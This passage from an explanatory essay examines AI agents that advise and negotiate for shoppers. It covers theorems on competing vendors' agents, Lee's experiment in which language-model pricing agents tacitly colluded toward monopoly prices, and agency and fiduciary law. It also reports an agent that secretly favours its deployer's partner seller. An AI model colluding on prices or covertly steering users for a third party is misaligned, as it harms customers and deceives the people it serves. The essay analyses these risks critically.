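Maker A's agent would steer her to the wrong boiler, and maker B's agent exaggerates how much better its own boiler is. But the average of their values equals hers exactly, so ε is zero. Whenever she would gain from learning the truth, the agents also gain on average, so at least one of them must gain. If she were about to buy boiler A out of ignorance, maker B's agent could raise its payoff from 0.2 to 1.0 by correcting her.

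### Why the user loses at most 2ε + δ

Collina and colleagues prove three main results, each comparing the user's outcome with what one perfectly loyal agent would have achieved for her. In the first, the user consults every agent and reasons perfectly. If a loyal agent could have led her to her best option, she loses at most 2ε in any equilibrium.

The second result allows for a user who makes mistakes. She reports her honest estimates in every round, then usually picks the option that looks best. She sometimes picks another, and is more likely to pick options that look better. She might also react differently to the same honest advice depending on which vendor's agent gave it. If this changes her outcome by at most δ, she loses at most 2ε + δ compared with using one helpful agent and making the same kind of mistakes. In the third result, she compares all the agents in advance, uses only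 the best one, and again loses at most 2ε.

In the proof for the fallible user, let E be her expected utility in some equilibrium, and let V be her utility when one agent advises her as helpfully as a loyal agent would. Suppose a single vendor switches its agent to this helpful rule.

1. No vendor gains by switching, because otherwise it would already have done so. Each vendor's utility after its own switch is therefore no higher than its utility in equilibrium.
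2. Multiply each vendor's inequality by its weight in the mix (taking weights that add up to 1) and add the inequalities together.
3. On the equilibrium side, market alignment means that the vendors' weighted total is at most E − c + ε.
4. On the other side, each term describes a switch by a different vendor. Since these switches lead to outcomes that differ by at most δ, one of them can stand in for all the others at a cost of at most δ. Market alignment then means that the total is at least V − c − ε − δ.
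5. So V − c − ε − δ ≤ E − c + ε. The constant c cancels, which leaves E ≥ V − 2ε − δ.

If the user reasons perfectly, δ disappears, because once she has learned which option is best, she takes it no matter whose agent told her.

Now suppose that both makers' agents also dislike repair, and value it at 0.3 less than the householder does. The guarantee still holds if repair is always her worst option, because the vendors' shared aim only turns her away from something she wouldn't have chosen. Weights of 0.1 on maker A's agent and 0.3 on maker B's, with a constant of 0.36, still reproduce 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4 exactly.

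It matters once repair might be her best option. Suppose the fault could be minor, in which case a repair is worth 0.9 to her and 0.6 to each agent. The two boilers average 0.6 for her and for each agent, so she values the repair at 0.3 more than that average, while the agents value it the same as the average. No weighting of the agents' values can reproduce her difference of 0.3. The constant can at best split that difference, so the smallest possible ε is 0.15 and the guarantee allows a loss of 0.3.

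A loss of that size would make the guarantee worthless to her. If the fault is as likely to be minor as serious, she would get 0.8 on average with full information, so she is guaranteed only 0.5, less than the 0.7 she could get by buying boiler B without asking anyone.

She might still do better than the guarantee. Maker A's agent values a repair at 0.6 and the sale of boiler B at 0.4, so it would gain by telling her that the fault is minor. But if both makers belonged to one parent company that wanted to avoid repairs, maker A's agent might value the repair at less than 0.4, and then neither agent would have a reason to tell her that the fault is minor.

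### Tests of market alignment

The theorems are useful only if real sets of agents come close to market alignment. Collina and colleagues first tested this on ETHICS, a collection of short moral scenarios. To stand in for the human user, they told a language model to answer like an ordinary person and had it score 1,000 scenarios. They then reworded its instructions 100 times to produce 100 imperfect agents. The best weighted mix of these agents had a squared error about 52% lower than the best single agent's.

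A second test used the MovieLens film ratings, and the target was each film's average rating from real viewers. The best mix of agents reduced the error by about 75%, or 71% if the weights had to add up to 1. A plain average of the agents did worse than the best single agent, so the weights matter. The results were similar when the agents had quite different characters, such as a utilitarian philosopher or a fan of action films.

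The third test used OpinionQA, which contains Americans' answers to opinion surveys and those of nine language models. Collina and colleagues sampled 50 people on each survey panel and tried to reproduce each person's answers. The best mix of models consistently matched those answers more closely than the best single model, and adding models generally helped.

None of this closely resembles a sales conversation. The agents in the ETHICS and MovieLens tests differed in their wording or character, while maker A's agent differs from the householder because it has something to sell. The tests also measured average error, whereas ε is the largest error on any option. A mix could match a shopper's views on 99 options but be far off on the one that every seller wants her to overlook.

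Collina and colleagues also simulated the version in which the user picks one agent, with up to six agents and a handful of states and options. The user's utility never fell below the theoretical minimum, though it sometimes equaled it. In most cases, going from one agent to two raised the user's utility significantly. But the simulated agents were tables of numbers, and a program worked out their best moves. The simulations confirm the mathematics but don't show that a deployed language model would find the same moves.

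### Rules that change and users who err

A real vendor can change its agent's conversation rule in an afternoon by rewriting the agent's standing instructions. Collina and colleagues defend fixed rules on the ground that a model takes a lot of time and money to train and then stays the same for a while, but this is true of the weights, not the instructions. They accept that fixed rules will become less realistic as agents begin to remember and adapt, and suggest that models of cheap talk may then fit better. In that case, Krishna and Morgan's bleaker results would apply again to questions with a single dimension.

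The user also has to know the rules. A company that buys software every month can learn how each supplier's agent behaves, but a homeowner may buy a boiler only once in fifteen years. She would have to rely on other people's experience, perhaps through published tests.

The vendors must also know that they are competing. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. Market alignment holds exactly, because her scores are the sum of the two lawyers' scores. But if each lawyer believes that no one else is advising her, the prosecutor reveals nothing and the defence lawyer reveals just enough to make acquittal look reasonable. The judge then averages 5/3 instead of 2, no better than if she had convicted everyone without listening. The householder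 should therefore tell every agent that she is also asking its rivals.

The theory also makes strong assumptions about the user's judgement. In the first result, she draws the right conclusion from every conversation, and in the second, she makes only convenient, predictable mistakes. Real shoppers lose track when there are too many agents to follow, and they can give too much weight to the first offer they receive.

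Collina and colleagues extend the result for the fallible user to show that she can get close to the best possible outcome, assuming that her information and the agents' information overlap rather than complete each other. But with three options, their proof requires about 180 trillion rounds of messages to ensure that her estimates are within 0.1 of the truth 95% of the time. Ordinary conversations might need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

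The original model has only one user, or many users who all want the same things. Its sequel, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), considers users with different aims. A version of the guarantee still holds if each provider can tailor its agent to each user, but it can fail if everyone gets the same agent. In one example with two providers and two users, each provider would like to inform one of the users but cares more about keeping the other uninformed. Since anything an agent reveals would reach both users, neither provider's agent reveals anything. Tailoring solves this problem, but it requires each provider to know whom it is dealing with, so users lose some of the privacy that direct dealing seemed to offer.

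### Vendors that cooperate or share an aim

In the proof, one vendor changes its rule while the others keep theirs, so maker B faces no response if its agent reveals that boiler A is noisy. In a real market the two makers compete every day, and maker A's agent can respond by bringing up boiler B's leaks. Both makers might do better by keeping quiet about each other's flaws. They could reach this understanding without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion.

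AI agents already do something similar with prices in the laboratory. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had language models from four providers set prices for four competing firms over 200 rounds. Lee told each model to maximise its firm's long-run profit, did not mention cooperation, and gave the models no way to communicate. Each unit cost 1.00 to make. Ordinary competition would have led to a price of about 1.33, and a monopoly would have charged 2.05.

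When all four firms used Anthropic's Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made. Four firms using Google's Gemini captured 72%, and four using DeepSeek captured 24%. Firms using OpenAI's GPT captured none, but customers didn't benefit because the firms' prices drifted above the monopoly level.

Lee found that mixing models did not by itself reduce collusion, though one would hope that different models would find it harder to cooperate. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than the corresponding single-model markets, and markets that included Claude were less so. Only the market with one firm per model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. The model that pushed prices up also earned less than the other colluding models, which undercut it slightly, so a regulator looking for the firm with the highest profits could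 pick the wrong one.

Lee used each provider's cheapest model at its lowest reasoning setting, so other models may behave differently. Real firms also differ in ways that make cooperation harder. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that differences in patience undermine it, because an impatient seller has more to gain by undercutting the others now. But the danger exists in real markets too. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations, where margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software but not when only one did.

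A personal agent might not protect the householder from this. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso on "vertical tacit collusion", in which a platform and its sellers, without any agreement, separately learn to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, and the customer pays more as a result.

Vendors can also fail the householder without cooperating, if they all want the same thing. All four vendors want her to replace her boiler. Adding more makers would give her better information about boilers, but none of them would argue for the repair. She would do better to ask a heating engineer who earns his living from repairs. The sequel's theorem supports this, since it requires market alignment only among some subset of the agents. One well-chosen adviser can complete such a subset, and the presence of other vendors doesn't undo its alignment.

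Agents may also share mistakes that none of their owners intended. Collina and colleagues show that if every developer tries to serve the user's real interests but makes random errors, those errors average out as the number of agents grows. By their formula, with three options and ten possible states of the world, 355 agents would be enough to bring ε down to 0.1 with 95% confidence. However, the formula assumes that errors are independent, and agents' errors are not.

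*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Using better models may not make these errors less similar, because the more accurate models had more closely correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

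Models also tend to share opinions. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that most pairs of models lean the same way across topics, and that models from the same family are the most alike. If both boiler makers build their agents on one company's model, the householder may hear two sales pitches with the same errors and omissions. Maker B has a commercial reason to have its agent correct a false claim about boiler A, but the agent can't correct a mistake that its own model shares.

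### Choosing one agent after comparing them all

The third result needs the fewest assumptions. Each provider fixes the rule its agent follows. The user works out how well each agent would serve her across the decisions she expects to face, and from then on consults only the best one. Collina and colleagues compare this to an employer who tries out several AI providers and signs a contract with one.

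She loses at most 2ε, regardless of δ. If the winning agent were serving her badly, any other provider could attract her by offering the most helpful rule. She would then talk only to that provider's agent, so it doesn't matter which provider makes the offer. Market alignment ensures that at least one of them would want to. Unlike the first result, this one doesn't require a loyal agent to be capable of leading her to her best option.

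The householder could combine rivalry with the single agent that the case for direct dealing seemed to reject. She could have providers compete to be her personal agent, then have the winner deal with the makers, the marketplace and the lender. The providers' competition for her business would protect her, with or without a legal duty of loyalty. She would also avoid questioning every agent each time she bought something.

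The hard part is comparing the agents. Someone replacing her boiler can't first test a dozen agents on a hundred purchases, but a consumer organisation could. Visa's trial of personal agents was a step towards such testing, although it did not set out to find whom the agents favoured.

The comparison also goes out of date. A provider that behaved well during the comparison could start favouring its partners once it had won her as a customer, and the theorem excludes this only by assuming that the rules stay fixed. She would have to repeat the comparison from time to time and be willing to leave its service, even after her agent had spent years learning about her.

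## One intermediary for both sides, and the law of dual representation

Whether the householder sends her own agent or talks to the vendors' agents herself, each side still hides things from the other. Suppose she agrees to buy boiler B for $5,400, with installation in six days. She hasn't mentioned that she will be paying for a hotel until the house is warm, because maker B might have charged her more. Maker B hasn't mentioned that a cancellation has just left a crew free tomorrow, because she might have asked for a discount. Installing the boiler tomorrow would save both of them money, but neither suggests it.

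A neutral intermediary could suggest it if both sides told the intermediary what they were hiding from each other. A personal agent would press harder for a low price, but maker B would never confide in it.

### Why the timing of a confidence matters

People in a negotiation have good reason to withhold information. Yang and Nyarko (2026) point out in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* that someone who reveals a secret shares the benefit if it leads to a better deal but bears the whole risk that the other side will exploit it. People also miss opportunities by treating every issue as a contest. Yang and Nyarko cite a review of 32 studies in which the parties to one agreement in five wanted the same outcome on some issue and still failed to get it.

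A promise of confidentiality doesn't solve this problem while the price is open, because each side still has a reason to lie if its answer affects the price. Suppose the householder would pay up to $7,000 and maker B would accept as little as $5,000. A go-between asks each for their limit in confidence and sets the price halfway between. If both answer honestly, the price is $6,000. If she claims that her limit is $5,600, the price falls to $5,300 and she saves $700. But maker B can also gain by lying. If it claims to need at least $6,000 while she claims a limit of $5,600, the go-between will conclude that no deal is possible, and they will lose a sale worth $2,000 to them jointly.

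In 1985, the negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa proposed a way around this, which he called a post-settlement settlement. The two sides first reach a deal as they normally would. A neutral third party then talks to each of them privately and proposes a replacement. If either refuses, the first deal stands. Once the householder and maker B have agreed on $5,400, she can safely mention the hotel, since maker B can't raise the price without her consent.

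A sceptic could say that this second stage is just another negotiation in which people have a better fallback. Yang and Nyarko take this objection seriously, citing evidence that a better fallback can make people less open and a theoretical result that adding a mediator doesn't by itself give rational people a reason to disclose more. She also still has some reason to keep the hotel bill secret after the price is fixed. A go-between that knows about the bill might propose that she get her boiler tomorrow in return for buying a service plan.

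But people seem to be more open once the price is settled. Yang and Nyarko describe an experiment by Onderstal and Yang in which suppliers competed for a project and knew which location the buyer would like best. When that location was also the cheapest for suppliers, revealing it early could lower the price. Only 42% of bidders recommended the buyer's favourite location before the auction, but 94% of winning suppliers did afterwards.

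### A trial with 344 negotiators

Yang and Nyarko tested Raiffa's procedure in January 2026, with a language model as the neutral party, and published the results in December. They recruited American adults online and paired them to negotiate the sale of a web domain. One played a geography teacher who had bought the domain by mistake, and the other a small-business owner who wanted it. 344 people negotiated by text chat, and the main analysis covers the 319 who reached an agreement and completed the survey.

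For the control group, the first deal was final. In the treatment group, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately for three minutes. The interviewer had the first deal and the chat transcript but not each role's confidential instructions, so it could learn people's private aims only from what they chose to tell it. A second program, also running on GPT-4.1, read both interviews and drafted a replacement deal. Each person then privately accepted or rejected the replacement.

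Both people accepted the new deal in 65 of the 75 pairs, or 87%. In nine pairs only one person accepted, and in one pair neither did. People in the treatment group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 on a seven-point scale, against 4.90 in the control group, a difference of 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 1.11). The treatment group also thought the agreement was fairer, liked the process more and believed that the other side was happier. The two groups found their agreements equally clear.

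The new deals kept the same price in 73 of the 75 pairs and lowered it in the other two. Every proposal added other terms, most often the timing and method of payment (70 pairs) and responsibility for the transfer and its fees (65 pairs). Only 12 of these pairs had put anything besides the price in the relevant part of their own agreement, and much of what people wrote there only restated the price or who owned the domain.

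This pattern leaves some doubt about how much the secrets mattered, because a decent standard contract would also have said when the buyer should pay and who should transfer the domain. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of confiding in someone neutral from the benefit of having a competent drafter. A third group that received a proposal without private interviews would have helped to distinguish them.

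The software also seems to have raised many ideas itself. Public recognition or promotion came up in 109 of the 152 interviews, more than any other topic, but only 29 of the 105 people with a recorded view clearly wanted it. A go-between that suggests things can help people who haven't thought about what they want, but it can also steer them.

The stakes were low and less adversarial than usual. Participants earned $3, plus up to $3 more depending on how good the final agreement was for them, and both members of a pair could earn the full bonus. Nobody had to carry out the terms, so the imaginary teacher could promise free technical help without providing it, whereas maker B would have to send a real crew. Yang and Nyarko measured how people felt about their deals, not what the deals were worth. They acknowledge that some of the extra satisfaction may have come from an interviewer's attention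 or from hearing that the offer was "win-win", since the control group had no comparable conversation.

Earlier software did much worse. Yang and Nyarko cite a 1997 study in which 14 pairs with an inefficient first deal reached the post-settlement stage. Six reopened the deal and three improved it. In a much larger 2016 study of a system called Inspire, 163 pairs had reached an inefficient deal. Of these, 52 entered the second stage and 21 got a better deal, about one in eight of the 163.

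The older programs calculated their suggestions from preferences people had entered as numbers before bargaining. Those preferences often changed during the negotiation, and Inspire didn't let people update them. People also had to resume talks with each other to get any improvement. A language model can ask what they want now and write the new deal for them. This plausibly explains some of the difference, but the results aren't directly comparable. The older studies counted a success only when a new deal scored higher on the parties' stated preferences, while Yang and Nyarko counted acceptances. Some of their 65 pairs may have accepted a longer contract that was worth no more to them than the first.

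If the results hold up in real sales, they support a narrower role for the neutral intermediary than replacing the personal agent. Someone still has to bargain over the price, which the householder could do herself or through her own agent before bringing in the intermediary.

### Consent in American agency law

A go-between that acts for both sides would be a dual agent, which American agency law normally forbids. Section 8.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) requires an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. Section 8.03 prohibits the agent from dealing with the principal on behalf of an adverse party, and section 8.05 prohibits it from using or communicating the principal's confidential information for its own purposes or a third party's.

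A principal can lift these bans by consenting under the conditions in section 8.06. The agent must act in good faith and deal fairly when obtaining consent. It must disclose all the material facts that it knows, or should know, would reasonably affect the principal's judgement, unless she has made clear that she already knows them or doesn't want to. The consent must cover either a specific transaction or a specified type of transaction that she could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship.

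Ticking a box to agree that a service "may also act for other parties" would probably not meet this standard. The householder wouldn't know that the other party was maker B, or that maker B paid the service for every sale. She could give proper consent if the service told her these things before it started work. Maker B would have to consent too.

Even with consent, an agent who acts for both sides of a transaction must deal with each in good faith and treat each fairly. The agent must also tell each side that it acts for the other, and disclose any other facts that would reasonably affect that side's judgement, unless that side already knows them or doesn't want to know them.

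This duty of disclosure conflicts with the main reason for having a neutral intermediary. The householder's $7,000 ceiling would certainly affect maker B's judgement about what to charge, so section 8.06, read literally, would require the go-between to reveal it, while section 8.05 would forbid this without her consent. The exception offers a way to resolve this conflict. Before confiding anything, each side could declare that it doesn't wish to know the other's limits, deadlines or reasons. The go-between would then have to keep to a clear list of what it would pass on, such as defects in the boiler, and what it would not.

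Estate agents who represent both buyer and seller already work under rules of this kind. Stimmel Law, a law firm, points out that a mistake by a dual agent counts as a mistake by both principals, so neither can hold the other liable for it. By this reasoning, if a shared agent ordered a boiler of the wrong size, the householder couldn't hold maker B liable, because the agent was hers too. She would have to claim against the go-between. If maker B's own agent had made the mistake, she might have had a claim against maker B, which is more likely to be able to pay.

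Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act, which forbids users to waive an agent's duties, would leave much less room for consent of this kind.

### English law and the car dealers

English law has a similar rule about consent. In the 1996 case *Mothew (T/a Stapley and Co) v Bristol and West Building Society*, Lord Justice Millett explained that a fiduciary who acts for two principals with potentially conflicting interests needs the informed consent of both. Otherwise the fiduciary breaches the duty of undivided loyalty, even if neither principal has yet been harmed. He noted that lawyers sometimes call this the double employment rule.

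The case concerned a solicitor who acted for both a couple buying a house in Romford for £73,000 and the building society lending them £59,000. According to Estates Gazette's *Bristol & West Building Society v Mothew (t/a Stapely & Co)*, he admitted negligently failing to disclose certain facts to the lender, but the Court of Appeal held that the lender had not established a breach of trust. An agent with two principals can therefore be careless towards one without being disloyal to it. A shared AI agent that inadvertently failed to tell the lender about the householder's other debts might be negligent in the same way.

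The rule is more relaxed when an agent acts for competitors on the same side of a market. isurv's *Kelly v Cooper* summarises a Bermuda case in which the same estate agents were selling two neighbouring houses for different owners. The American businessman Ross Perot offered to buy one and showed an interest in the other, and he and his family later bought both. The owner of the second house complained that he could have asked for more if the agents had told him of Perot's plans.

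He lost in the Privy Council in London, which hears final appeals from Bermuda. The court reasoned that estate agents make their living by acting for many sellers whose interests conflict. The contract determined how far the agents' duty of loyalty went. According to the headnote to the law report, the court read into it a term that let them act for rival sellers and keep each one's information confidential.

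A provider of personal agents would be in a similar position. On a freezing weekend, it might have 500 users looking for the last 40 boilers in a region. *Kelly v Cooper* suggests that an English court could let it serve them all and keep their budgets secret from one another, because its customers would expect it to have other customers. But a buyer wouldn't expect her agent to work for the seller too, so this reasoning is a weaker defence for a provider that secretly acts for maker B.

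Many intermediaries owe no duty of loyalty. The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025) explains its ruling on claims by three sets of customers who bought cars on credit. In each case, the dealer found a lender and took a commission from it. The customers heard nothing about the commission, or only that the dealer might receive one. They argued that the dealers had been working for them and that the commissions were bribes or secret profits. The Court of Appeal accepted this argument, but the Supreme Court rejected it.

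The court held that an offer to find someone the best deal is not an offer to act selflessly. The dealers had never promised to put their own interests aside. They were obviously trying to sell cars, and arranging the loan was part of the sale. They also had no authority to enter into a contract on the customer's behalf.

The UK Supreme Court's full judgment in *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Ltd* (2025) compares the dealers to a shop assistant who says whether a coat suits a customer and a wine waiter who recommends a bottle. Both give advice in the customer's interests, but neither undertakes to act only for the customer. Neither a customer's trust nor their dependence on someone more powerful is enough to create a duty of loyalty. The duty requires an undertaking of loyalty, either express or one that a court would infer from the circumstances.

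The boiler marketplace's agent might offer to find the householder "the best finance for your needs", and she might tell it all about her income and debts. Under the Supreme Court's approach, she would probably still be dealing with a salesperson, because confiding in the agent doesn't oblige the marketplace to be loyal to her.

One of the customers, Mr Johnson, won on another ground, under the Consumer Credit Act, which lets courts intervene when the relationship between a lender and a borrower is unfair. The commission in his case came to 25% of his loan and 55% of the total cost of his credit. The paperwork suggested that the dealer was choosing from a panel of lenders, when it had agreed to give one of them first refusal. Mr Johnson hadn't read the documents, but the UK Supreme Court doubted that the lender could reasonably have expected someone in his position to read and understand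 them in detail. The court awarded him the commission with interest.

The Financial Conduct Authority acted more broadly than the court. Two days after the ruling, it said it would consult on a compensation scheme for motor-finance customers, according to CMS's *Secret commissions* (2025). Consumers can therefore have some protection from a disloyal intermediary without showing that it was their agent, although they may need a statute or a regulator to get it.

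### Secret payments to a loyal agent

Customers have much stronger remedies when the intermediary does owe them loyalty. The UK Supreme Court confirmed that the customer can then recover a secret commission from whoever paid it, without proving that it caused any loss. The only defence is the customer's fully informed consent, and telling her that the agent "may" receive a payment isn't enough to obtain it.

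An older case the court discussed shows how strict this rule is. Hovenden, a tobacco merchant, bought £28,000 worth of cigars and cigarettes over many years on the advice of its own buyers. It then discovered that the supplier had been paying those buyers 2.5% of each invoice, or about £700 in total. A jury found the prices fair and awarded Hovenden a farthing, the smallest coin in circulation, but the appeal judges held that it could recover the full £700.

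One of those judges, Lord Justice Romer, reasoned that courts won't ask why someone paid the bribe and will presume that it influenced the agent, whatever the evidence. Another judge had earlier explained that it would be almost impossible to find out how a bribe had affected someone's mind.

The same difficulty arises with AI agents. Goodman doubted that anyone could prove why an agent recommended boiler A rather than boiler B. Under the bribery rule, the householder wouldn't have to prove that. If her agent's provider owed her a duty of loyalty, she would need to show only that maker A knew the provider was acting for her and secretly paid it. The record of a payment in two companies' accounts is easier to interpret than a model's reasoning.

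She might even be able to get out of the contract. In a 1927 case described in the same judgment, a borrower's agent negotiated a loan and took a hidden commission from the moneylender. The court held that the borrower could set the loan aside. A lender that secretly rewarded personal agents for bringing it customers could have its loans set aside too.

The rule doesn't cover a provider that favours its own products, because nobody has paid a bribe, so the user would have to rely on the general ban on conflicts of interest. It also doesn't protect a customer whose intermediary never undertook to be loyal. A notice that a service earns commissions may therefore help its provider even if it is too vague to excuse an agent that owes loyalty, because it can help show that the service never promised loyalty.

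### Secret instructions from the company that deploys the agent

The AI agents consumers use today may be closer to the car dealer than to the solicitor. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopper who wants an item for less than $500. Her AI agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it for $450 because the company that deployed the agent has a deal with that seller. The shopper gets what she asked for within her budget and never learns about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

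Riedl and Desai use the example to separate loyalty from helpfulness. AI developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The agent in the example was helpful because it followed the shopper's instructions, and its choice caused no obvious harm. But it deprived her of a benefit she would have had under agency law. A standing instruction to prefer certain sellers could produce this result even in a model that had learned to be helpful to everyone.

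OpenAI's Model Spec of February 2025 included an example in which a shop's assistant declines to sell a customer a competitor's product and describes the shop's own products instead. This is fine when the customer knows she is talking to the shop. But if a company gave the same instruction to a personal shopping agent, she would think it was searching the whole market. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) says that an AI agent that followed such instructions would legally be the agent of the company that deployed it, not of the user.

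They note that this kind of conflict already occurs in commerce, since an AI shopping service called Daydream takes a 20% commission on sales. If Daydream were the shopper's legal agent in the United States, section 8.02 of the Restatement would forbid it to take the commission without her informed consent.

Whether a provider counts as the user's legal agent may depend on how it presents itself. A company that advertises "an agent that negotiates for you" comes much closer to promising loyalty than any of the car dealers did. But the Supreme Court also told judges to look carefully at the terms of any contract, and providers of consumer AI services generally accept no fiduciary duties in their standard terms. A court could have to choose between the advertisement and the contract. The householder can at least check whether a service's advertising matches its terms before she confides in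 it.

Desai and Riedl would use agency law as a list of harms that engineers should design against, and would add loyalty and disclosure to the aims of training. A rule against secretly taking a seller's money is easier to specify and test than a general instruction to be loyal. Desai and Riedl don't think courts should simply apply the law of human agents to software, because they worry that treating software as an agent in its own right would let the companies behind it avoid responsibility.

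### One company, or one model, on both sides

If one company provided both the householder's personal agent and maker B's sales agent, she might never know, because the two could have different names and appear on different websites.

If the company only supplies software that other firms run, it may not be representing anyone, just as a telephone company doesn't represent the people on a call. But if it operates both agents and promises both the householder and maker B that it will negotiate for them, it looks much more like a broker with two clients. Section 8.03 would then require informed consent from both.

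A provider with thousands of business clients couldn't usefully list them all when someone signs up. It could instead tell her when her agent is about to open talks with maker B. The provider would need to explain that it runs both agents, how it earns money from each, and what information they share. She would have to accept or refuse herself, because if her agent could accept on her behalf, the company with the conflict of interest would in effect be giving consent to itself.

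A company that runs a separate copy of its model for each side may still have a conflict. In computing, the copies may well count as two agents, since each has its own instructions and conversation, and neither needs access to what the other has seen. But the Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, a term that includes companies. On that definition, neither copy is a legal agent, so the number of copies doesn't settle whether the company is acting for both sides.

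Participants in Yang and Nyarko's system were dealing with one intermediary, though a software engineer might count three agents, one for each interview and one for the proposal.

Conversely, both sides can use the same model without any company acting for both. Suppose the householder's bank and maker B license a model from the same developer, and each runs it on its own computers with its own instructions. The two copies are like two lawyers who went to the same university. They may think alike and miss the same points, which is a reason to want a different model on her side, but this isn't dual representation. Two copies run by one company are more like two lawyers in the same firm, which collects fees from both clients even if it gives the lawyers separate files and tells them not to talk to each other.

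Separate files are worth having because they could keep the householder's $7,000 ceiling away from maker B's agent. An auditor could check the separation by examining which data each agent had access to. Desai and Riedl suggest that companies with several roles in a market may have to build walls of this kind between their services.

A wall wouldn't change the company's incentives, however. If it earns a fee whenever two of its agents conclude a sale, it gains by instructing or training both to reach agreement. The householder's agent might then bargain competently over the boiler, without revealing the most she would pay, and still not mention that she could have the old one repaired for $600. An auditor looking for this bias would have to examine the instructions and the fees, and compare how often the agent walks away from deals with the company's other clients and from deals with outsiders.

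### Can a company be loyal to its users and its shareholders?

Yang and Nyarko call their go-between an information fiduciary. The term, which they trace to the legal scholar Jack Balkin and others, describes someone who receives sensitive information and must not use it against the person who disclosed it. This duty is narrower than a personal agent's loyalty, since it doesn't require the go-between to seek the lowest price.

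Even this narrower duty is controversial. As Yang and Nyarko summarise the dispute, Lina Khan and David Pozen argued in 2019 that a for-profit platform can't reconcile a duty of loyalty to its users with its duty to its shareholders. A company that makes its money by exploiting people's data would have to give up that money to protect them. Khan and Pozen feared that calling such companies fiduciaries would do little except delay stronger measures aimed at the structure of the industry.

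Andrew Tuch replied in 2021 that the law routinely deals with fiduciaries who owe duties to several principals. He also argued that Khan and Pozen had confused the duties of a company with those of its managers. A company's directors owe their duties to the company, while the company itself can owe duties to its customers. The directors of a firm that manages trusts, for example, can't take money from the trusts to increase profits for shareholders.

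Tuch seems right that the two duties are logically compatible. The Supreme Court similarly noted in the car-finance case that a trustee may have to choose between beneficiaries with competing interests, and acts properly if the choice is disinterested. A neutral intermediary would do much the same. But logical compatibility doesn't fully answer Khan and Pozen, who were also concerned with what companies would do in practice. A provider that depends on advertising or commissions has a reason to interpret its duty as narrowly as it can.

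Yang and Nyarko think the objection has less force against their system, which serves two individuals in a single transaction and doesn't make money from their information. That was true in the experiment, where the researchers paid for everything. A commercial intermediary would need an income, and the fairest arrangement might be for the buyer and seller to split a fixed fee equally, whether or not they reach a deal.

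Even then the two sides wouldn't be equally valuable as customers. The householder might use the service once in fifteen years, while maker B might use it 5,000 times a year and could move all that business to a competitor. The go-between would therefore have a reason to please maker B even without a secret payment. It could propose terms that both sides prefer to their first deal but give maker B most of the gain. If installing the boiler tomorrow saved the two sides $600 in total, the householder would probably accept a proposal that gave her $50 of it, because she wouldn't know about the other $550.

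An auditor with records of many sales could detect this by comparing how the go-between divides the gains between frequent and occasional customers. Buyers could also act as a group, for instance by having a consumer organisation choose a go-between for thousands of households. The go-between would then risk losing as much business by disappointing its buyers as by disappointing maker B.

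## How many agents a person can keep track of

Someone who deals directly with four vendors' agents has to remember what each one offered, notice when an offer changes, and check each agent's claims, which it has a reason to exaggerate. The theory of competing agents assumes that users can do all this. A personal agent would take over most of the work, but the user would then have to monitor the personal agent.

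The most useful evidence on how much people can manage comes from operators of robots and drones, volunteers watching simulated aircraft gauges, and programmers running several coding agents at once. Nearly all of it concerns machines that serve the person using them, so it needs care when applied to agents that work for someone else, such as a boiler maker.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines or agents that one person can manage at once. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich estimate it for robots from neglect time (how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator turns to something else) and interaction time (how long the operator then needs to put it back on course).

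Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

While one robot works alone, the operator can attend to a number of others equal to its neglect time divided by the interaction time each one needs. The total she can manage is one more than that, because it includes the robot she has just left. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) uses the same idea to work out how much multitasking a robot's autonomy and interface allow.

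Suppose the householder has several cooperative agents collecting quotes for her, and each works for 6 minutes before it needs 2 minutes of her attention. During those 6 minutes she can attend to three others, so she can manage four. If the agents work for sellers instead, she has to look up the warranty, compare the price elsewhere and work out what the agent left out. Each check then takes her 6 minutes, and she can manage only two. Olsen and Goodrich also note that people who don't trust a robot step in much sooner. If distrust leads her to check each agent after 3 minutes, she can't keep up with even two.

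The formula assumes that the operator turns to each robot the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, point out that people cause three kinds of delay. A drone waits while the operator decides what to do with it, which counts towards interaction time. It may have to queue while she deals with another drone. It may also wait because she hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell add the queueing and the unnoticed problems to the bottom of the fraction as waiting time:

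Fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

| Invented case | Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative agents | 6 min | 2 min | 0 | 4 |
| Cooperative agents, with delays | 6 min | 2 min | 1 min | 3 |
| Sellers' agents | 6 min | 6 min | 0 | 2 |
| Sellers' agents, with delays | 6 min | 6 min | 3 min | 1.7 |
| Sellers' agents, user returns early | 3 min | 6 min | 0 | 1.5 |

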